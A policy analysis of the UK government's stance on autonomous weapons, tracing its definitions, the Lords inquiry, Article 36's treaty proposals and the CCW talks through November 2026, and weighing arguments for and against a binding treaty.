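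Years of pressure from Article 36 and its allies may still have made officials more careful about the word. According to Parallel Parliament, the ministry later confirmed that parliamentarians had made representations about the definition, which shows that officials heard the criticism but not that they acted on it. Article 36 also had a reason to be generous about the effect of this pressure, since it was encouraging parliamentarians to continue. On this evidence, outside pressure possibly contributed to a small change in wording but had not yet changed the policy. In a Lords debate that November, a speaker complained that the government was still waiting for the experts in Geneva and keeping its definition in the meantime.

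In July 2018, Article 36 advised the government not to rush to replace its definition, and instead to work out what control people must keep over the choice of targets at particular places and times.

### From the Integrated Review to "context-appropriate human involvement"

The Integrated Review of March 2021 and its accompanying defence paper promised a large expansion of military AI. The Ministry of Defence would spend at least £6.6 billion on research and development over four years, and the RAF would get more than £2 billion for a combat air system that included swarming drones. In *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021), the UK campaign warned that this spending was going ahead in an "ethical vacuum".

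The campaign asked whether the old pledge about human intervention still held. It was worried because General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had suggested that an army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. The question was reasonable, although Carter was speculating and a robot that carries supplies isn't an autonomous weapon. Nothing the campaign quoted from either government paper settled whether British forces could use the loitering munition. The campaign also asked for a thorough consultation on the AI strategy that was due to follow.

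The ministry published that strategy in June 2022 with a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. In an annex, it said it was unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy no longer applied only to weapons that could understand higher-level intent.

This was a real change for the loitering munition, which the policy covers because it identifies, selects and attacks targets. But the policy gives very little guidance on whether the human involvement is appropriate. One minister could approve the munition because engineers tested it, lawyers reviewed it and an officer chose the area, while another could reject it because nobody would be watching when it attacked.

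In a joint statement, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK campaign welcomed the end of the "sci-fi-esque" definition and the recognition that ethics as well as law should determine where the line falls. But they complained that the new standard "could mean almost anything", and that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". They also said that the ministry had not mentioned limits on area and duration or the user's understanding of target profiles, that it had not indicated whether machines might fire automatically at people, and that there had been no public consultation.

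"Almost anything" is a slight exaggeration, because a weapon with no human involvement at all would fail, but hardly any weapon is like that.

The ministry later explained in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that it wanted the standard to vary because military uses of AI differ in their purpose, surroundings, threats and risks. A battle at sea or a very fast defensive system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would.

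This is a good argument against a single threshold for every weapon. The loitering munition might be acceptable over open sea, where the only radars belong to warships, and unacceptable near a port full of merchant ships. But the ministry could still publish thresholds that vary, just as published speed limits differ from road to road. For example, it could require commanders to set a maximum area and duration for every weapon of this kind, and then vary the figures.

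### The written answers of 2022

Parliamentarians asked nine written questions that summer, seeking more detail. UNA-UK published the UK campaign's analysis of the answers, which is more useful than most of either side's slogans because it shows how far the government and the campaign agreed.

The Bishop of Oxford asked for an assurance that weapons would be under human supervision whenever a decision was made to take a life. The government did not give one. It replied that people could also exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters in advance, and it had already warned in the policy paper that real-time supervision could constrain performance unnecessarily. The campaign accepted that control need not be in real time, and that limits on time, area and type of target could be enough for some weapons, such as missile defences.

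The two sides disagreed about whether the government should publicly state limits on the size of the area, the length of the flight and the breadth of the target profile. Neither thought that someone must always watch the loitering munition for six hours.

Ministers also said that weapons reviews would feed into the instructions for using each system. The instructions for the munition might well contain sensible limits, but neither Parliament nor the campaign could check because the reviews aren't public. The bishop had also asked what the government thought of the particular ethical problems of weapons that target people. The government replied only that it was aware of ethical concerns about misuse, and did not say it had made any specific assessment.

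In another answer, the government objected that a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems". The campaign replied that negotiators would write the definitions, as they do for any treaty.

### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords set up its committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars, which submitted evidence, later complained that the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment and that some seemed to struggle with the technology.

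Minor offered the committee a definition based on how a weapon works. The weapon's sensors gather information, it calculates whether this matches a target profile, and it applies force if there is a match. The loitering munition fits this definition exactly. She did not want the definition to include the word "lethal", because death is a possible result of using any weapon, not a feature of certain weapons.

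She also repeated the policy questions Article 36 had asked in 2019, the answers to which would settle most of what is unclear about the munition. Article 36 had asked whether people may use a weapon without knowing which physical signals will trigger it or what else might match its target profile. It had also asked whether the characteristics of the weapon's targets may change after launch without a person certifying the change, and whether users should set the number of strikes. If the government answered that users must know what else would match, an officer could not launch the munition near an airport without checking whether the civilian radars there resembled its target. Article 36 was still asking for answers that September, but Moyes's one recommendation to the government was to join the resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly that autumn.

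The ministry opposed adopting a definition. In evidence quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, it argued that an overly narrow one could quickly go out of date and hinder international discussions. The risk is real, but the argument is odd because the ministry had spent a decade defending a definition so narrow that no weapon met it. Other witnesses were more positive about the weapons themselves and thought they might reduce collateral damage, according to an Army Technology interview with the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane.

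In its report of 1 December 2023, the committee wanted the government to define a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging targets. Under the first definition, the loitering munition would be fully autonomous.

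This proposal was not radical. In March 2023 Britain had co-sponsored draft articles in Geneva with the United States and others, and Minor had quoted the articles' working definition to the committee. The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon is almost word for word the same.

The committee called for swift agreement on an "effective international instrument" that would prohibit systems unable to comply with humanitarian law. This was less than the campaigners wanted, as the committee accepted that the outcome could be either a binding treaty or non-binding measures, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. It did adopt the campaigners' language in asking for meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys.

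### The government's refusal to define

The ministry responded in February 2024. It agreed with most of what the committee said about training and accepted that it should be more open about its ethics panel's advice, but it refused to adopt any definition "at this time".

The ministry's main reason for not adopting an official definition was political. It argued that other participants in the debate would treat one as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) paraphrased this as a claim that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian attack, and added "Really?" The paraphrase leaves out a step, because the ministry feared the treaty that might follow a definition. Still, Britain would decide for itself whether to join a treaty, and it had already put its name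 to a definition in front of the same diplomats in the draft articles of 2023.

The government's reasoning is also circular. In 2022 it opposed a treaty partly because autonomous weapons had no agreed definition, and in 2024 it opposed a definition because one might lead to a treaty.

The ministry's other reason was better. The committee's definition depends on what a system can do, so it might include a weapon whose users had switched off its autonomous functions. That would be a bad result, particularly for a ship's missile defences that can run with or without autonomy. But careful drafting could fix this by basing the definition on whether a system is used autonomously, much as Minor's definition is based on how force is actually applied.

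The ministry also made a surprising concession by using the term "meaningful human control", which Article 36 had promoted for eleven years. It maintained that such control, "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", must be considered across a system's full lifecycle. The rest of that sentence greatly weakens the concession, because Article 36 wants control over each individual attack, whereas the ministry counts involvement at every stage from design to investigations after use. Good testing before launch could therefore help to justify a six-hour flight during which nobody knows what the munition is about to hit.

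Peers debated the response in April 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records that one peer asked what was preventing the government from adopting a definition and how new law would threaten defence interests. But some peers wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries, according to Computer Weekly.

The ministry had also promised a rulebook, *Dependable AI in Defence*, which it described as a guide to governance, accountability, processes and reporting. It issued the rulebook that November as JSP 936. Such rules can establish who must approve the loitering munition and who answers for it, but they don't by themselves set how large an area it may search.

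The government's argument did not change when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 predicted that competitors would not share common ethical standards, which closely matched the Conservative ministers' earlier warning that adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible" as Britain.

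## Should the UK back a treaty? The arguments and the government's replies

### The treaty Article 36 wants

Article 36's remedy for rivals with lower standards is a common set of rules. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024, Article 36 (2024) proposed a short treaty containing:

- a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people directly
- duties on users to understand what will trigger the weapon, assess the place where they will use it, and limit the area and duration of its operation
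- a ban on any system that nobody can use in line with those duties

The treaty would regulate how people make decisions rather than a category of hardware. Article 36 would count an armed drone as part of an autonomous weapon when a separate computer picks a truck from sensor data and sends the drone to strike it, but not when an operator picks the truck. The treaty would also cover missile defences such as Iron Dome, but would not ban them, because their users can control them and they don't target people.

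Article 36 wants states to agree on the general duties first and apply them to particular software later. Negotiators would not settle hard cases in advance, such as whether an army may use machine learning to build a target profile of a tank. This would help the treaty last. But each duty includes the word "sufficiently", so two governments could sign the treaty and still disagree about many weapons.

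The ban on targeting people is much clearer, but it needs a separate justification because it would apply even to weapons under close human control. Article 36 defends it mainly on moral grounds, because it considers harming people as a result of machine processing dehumanising. It compares the ban to the distinction states drew between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. It also sees legal risks. A machine might be biased by race, age or gender, and would probably fail to recognise soldiers who are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

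An automated gun that fires at any human figure carrying a rifle might shoot a soldier who has just dropped the rifle and raised both hands, and who is therefore legally protected. Better software would reduce this risk, but the moral argument that being killed by a machine is degrading doesn't depend on error rates. That argument is harder to square with a ban that covers only weapons that target people. A weapon that destroys a tank usually kills the crew too, and it isn't obvious that their deaths are less degrading because the sensor matched the shape of the hull. The ban is easier to defend as a simple rule that armies could follow than as a precise account of what makes a death degrading.

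Article 36 probably won't get this ban soon. The CCW's rolling text of draft elements did not include it, and Article 36 conceded in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a comment on the September 2025 talks, that this was unlikely to change in the near term. A year later, the expert group's chair did not mention such a ban when summarising the final elements, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This may be because the chair had increasingly concentrated on points that might win consensus. The ban still has support outside the expert group. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for it.

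### Whether existing law is enough

The government's main reply has hardly changed since March 2013, when the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Boillot responded that if the government believed the law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit; if it believed the law allowed them, that was a further reason for new law, since Britain had itself renounced them.

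The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the law could forbid some uses of a weapon and allow others, as it does with artillery. A commander may shell an isolated fort but not a crowded market, and this is not seen as a reason for a treaty on howitzers. The government took roughly this view in its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, where it called the law "technologically-agnostic, robust and flexible" and saw "no gap" in how it applied to autonomy.

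There is "no gap" in the sense that no weapon is exempt from the law, which Article 36 does not dispute. If "no gap" also means that the law already determines how much control a person must have, the claim is much harder to believe. Article 36 pointed out in an April 2016 briefing that states had no clear rule or consensus on the type or level of control the law required. States still had no settled answer ten years later. In September 2026 Russia told the CCW that humanitarian law fully applied to these weapons, a position much like Britain's, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

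Disagreement alone doesn't prove a gap in the law. Lawyers have argued about proportionality for decades, and most of them don't want to replace it. But Boillot's dilemma works better against a promise in the government's 2024 submission. The government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability, and declared that "no state should develop or deploy such systems". It allowed no exceptions, so it can't reply that the answer depends on the circumstances. If the law already forbids these weapons, a treaty would write down a rule that Britain accepts. If it doesn't, Britain wants every state to follow a rule that isn't legally binding.

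The government could answer that states can clarify the law without a treaty. It has proposed an "authoritative statement" of how humanitarian law applies, along with best practice, and it still promotes the draft articles it co-sponsored in 2023. So it accepts that the law needs explaining, but disagrees with Article 36 about whether the explanation should have legal force.

The government also opposes any attempt to "dilute" existing law. The worry is reasonable, because a state could read a list of specific duties as permission for whatever the list leaves out. Negotiators can also weaken a text to finish it. Austria complained in September 2026 that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes to the CCW elements at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were missing. But that happened in Britain's preferred forum, to a text without legal force, so keeping the rules voluntary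 does not prevent dilution.

### Whether weapons reviews can do the job

The government relies on weapons reviews to apply the law to new technology. In its submission, it also cited the duty to provide commanders with legal advisers and argued that autonomous functions could improve compliance by giving people better and faster information. These safeguards are sensible if a country takes them seriously.

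Article 36 doubted in 2016 that many countries carried out legal reviews of new weapons. Fewer than thirty were known to have a review process. No international body checked the results, states did not have to publish them, and only a state considering a weapon would review it. Article 36 also found a lack of evidence that reviews had stopped armies from adopting problematic weapons.

The count is now ten years old, and the lack of evidence is weaker support than it looks, because outsiders would probably never hear about a project that a secret review had stopped. Still, a government that wants others to trust its reviews could publish an example or two.

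A more basic objection is that reviews test weapons against existing rules, so even honest reviews can't supply a rule that states haven't agreed. British and French lawyers could examine the same weapon with equal care and reach opposite conclusions about how long it may search for targets, without either team making a mistake. Reviews also tend to cover particular purchases, so they could miss an autonomous weapon that an army creates by connecting drones it already owns to new software. The British government says its own checks continue throughout a system's life and include later changes. That should catch such weapons in Britain, but it doesn't oblige other states to run the same checks.

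Article 36 would keep reviews and expects reviewers to apply the treaty. It says some reviewers focus narrowly on explicit prohibitions. The ban on targeting people would therefore probably help those reviewers most, and the duties that depend on the word "sufficiently" would help them least, but the CCW elements leave out the ban.

### A treaty without the major powers

The United States, Russia and Israel are among about a dozen states that oppose binding rules, according to the global coalition's figures in Edwards's article. A treaty concluded in the next few years would therefore probably not include them. Boillot argued in 2013 that a treaty would still help, because the resulting stigma would make even states outside it less likely to develop or use these weapons. Minor made much the same argument to the new Labour government in 2024.

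Landmines offer some support for this. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but its forces used hardly any after 1991. Russia also stayed out and has laid these mines across Ukraine since 2022. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Stigma seems to have the most effect on states that don't badly need the weapon.

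Lately it has also lost force among states that did join. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. In a working paper that November, the United Kingdom (2025) alluded to these departures, noting that for more states the CCW's protocol would soon be the only treaty limit on landmines. The five governments had decided that they could no longer safely keep to a rule that Russia ignored. British ministers have a similar fear about autonomous weapons.

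The withdrawals are serious evidence against the campaigners' case, but they don't show that front-line states have given up on new weapons law. Finland gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave the landmine treaty, and two months later it joined a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Poland and the Baltic states did not join. Finland may have found the call easier to support because the negotiations would take place in the CCW, with Russia taking part.

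A treaty's ban on uncontrollable weapons should constrain Britain little, since Britain already says that it won't build them. A ban on targeting people could put Britain at a real disadvantage, because it has made no such promise, and an enemy could defend a trench with automatic guns while British troops had to operate theirs by hand. Negotiators could limit some of the other disadvantages, as they did in earlier treaties. Members of the cluster munitions treaty can fight alongside allies who haven't joined, and a member can leave the landmine treaty on six months' notice, though not in the middle of a war, when a government would be most likely to want to.

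Article 36's own account of what it wants to regulate also weakens the landmine precedent. Someone who finds a mine in a field can recognise and photograph it, but a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a person or a computer chose it as a target. It is hard to stigmatise a practice that outsiders can't see. A treaty could still affect companies and investors, as Boillot hoped, because national laws against developing such systems wouldn't depend on evidence from a battlefield. On balance, the argument from stigma gives Britain a reason to join, but a weaker one than the history of landmines suggests.

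### Geneva or New York

The government argued in 2024 that all the countries likely to develop these weapons must negotiate any international rules, because the rules must apply to those countries. It therefore calls the CCW's consensus rule "crucial". Article 36 wants a process that is open to every state but that no single state can block. It thinks the CCW has helped build a shared understanding and can still play a part. In advice to Labour, Minor put the General Assembly first.

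Britain is right that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out several of the states most likely to use autonomous weapons. But those states can take part in talks without being bound by any rules, and a consensus requirement gives a state that dislikes the rules no reason to agree to them. Requiring consensus can also stop a forum from functioning. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and skipped the general debate. Britain said it was disappointed that the meeting had dealt only with administrative and procedural matters.

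The General Assembly can't force a treaty on anyone either, since each state would still decide whether to join.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in 2025 that "treaty or no treaty" is a false choice. Britain could support negotiations among willing states while continuing to work on testing standards and military practice with everyone in Geneva. Minor argued that such a treaty could complement and influence other initiatives involving states outside it. The main drawback would be the diplomatic attention required, and perhaps some irritation in Washington.

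### Labour's record

Minor's July 2024 briefing quoted Labour's promises. Before he became Defence Secretary, John Healey had said that Labour would "lead moves in the UN" to negotiate new arms controls, including for AI. That September the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, complained at the General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules". But when parliamentarians asked in October whether ministers supported a treaty, a defence minister replied that Britain was working constructively on the CCW's existing mandate.

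In December 2023 Britain voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, but a state could do so without supporting a treaty. That resolution led to the report for which the government and Article 36 both wrote their 2024 submissions. A later resolution, which 156 states supported in committee in November 2025, went further by calling on CCW members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), though it did not start negotiations.

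In May 2025, at UN discussions in New York, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". Article 36 believes the purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject anywhere else. This is an inference about motives, but a plausible one, since the sponsors used the New York discussions to promote the CCW, which meets in Geneva.

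Four months later the CCW's supporters had a chance to move it forward. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, calling the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and declaring them ready to negotiate within the CCW. France, Germany and 14 other NATO members on Article 36's list joined the statement, but Britain did not.

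On 13 November 2025 the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty answered an MP who had asked whether Britain supported treaty negotiations in 2027. He praised the CCW as "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and supported completing its mandate, but did not say yes or no, according to Parallel Parliament. In the working paper it submitted the following week, the government called the rolling text a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", whereas the 42 states had said "negotiations".

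The simplest explanation for this is that the government doesn't want binding rules, as one would expect if it believes there is no gap in the law. Britain's preference for Geneva can't be the reason, because the 42 states wanted to negotiate there, and the consensus rule would have let Britain block any text it disliked. British diplomats may have been trying to avoid a split before the expert group finished its work, but France and Germany took that risk, and the group still reached consensus a year later.

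### The November 2026 conference

By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the convention's 128. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to open negotiations there.

The expert group had left the nature of its next mandate to the conference. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing, and asked for one to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The British delegate "warmly" welcomed the group's report but did not mention negotiations or legal force. The delegate looked forward to a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, which would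 require Russia's agreement.

Britain also had a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026), he promised the General Assembly that Britain would "deliver leadership in a changing world", an aim close to Starmer's two years earlier.

The conference ran from 16 to 20 November. The global coalition, Stop Killer Robots, counted 130 states worldwide that supported a binding treaty, but halfway through the week it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The lower number may include only states that took a position at the conference. By either count, supporters far outnumbered the dozen or so opponents.

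They did not get their mandate. States agreed to keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) more broadly blames big arms producers such as the United States and Russia for the "watered-down agreement". The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

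This outcome is close to what Britain had asked for in September, a new mandate in Geneva that everyone could accept. That doesn't show British diplomats worked to weaken the mandate, since Russia alone could have blocked a stronger one. But the government had declined to join the states pressing for negotiations in 2025, and it did not ask for negotiations at the preparatory meeting.

Campaigners reacted by looking for another forum. The day after the conference, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere." If enough governments agree, Britain will have to choose between joining negotiations that Russia can't block and waiting for the Geneva talks to finish in 2028.
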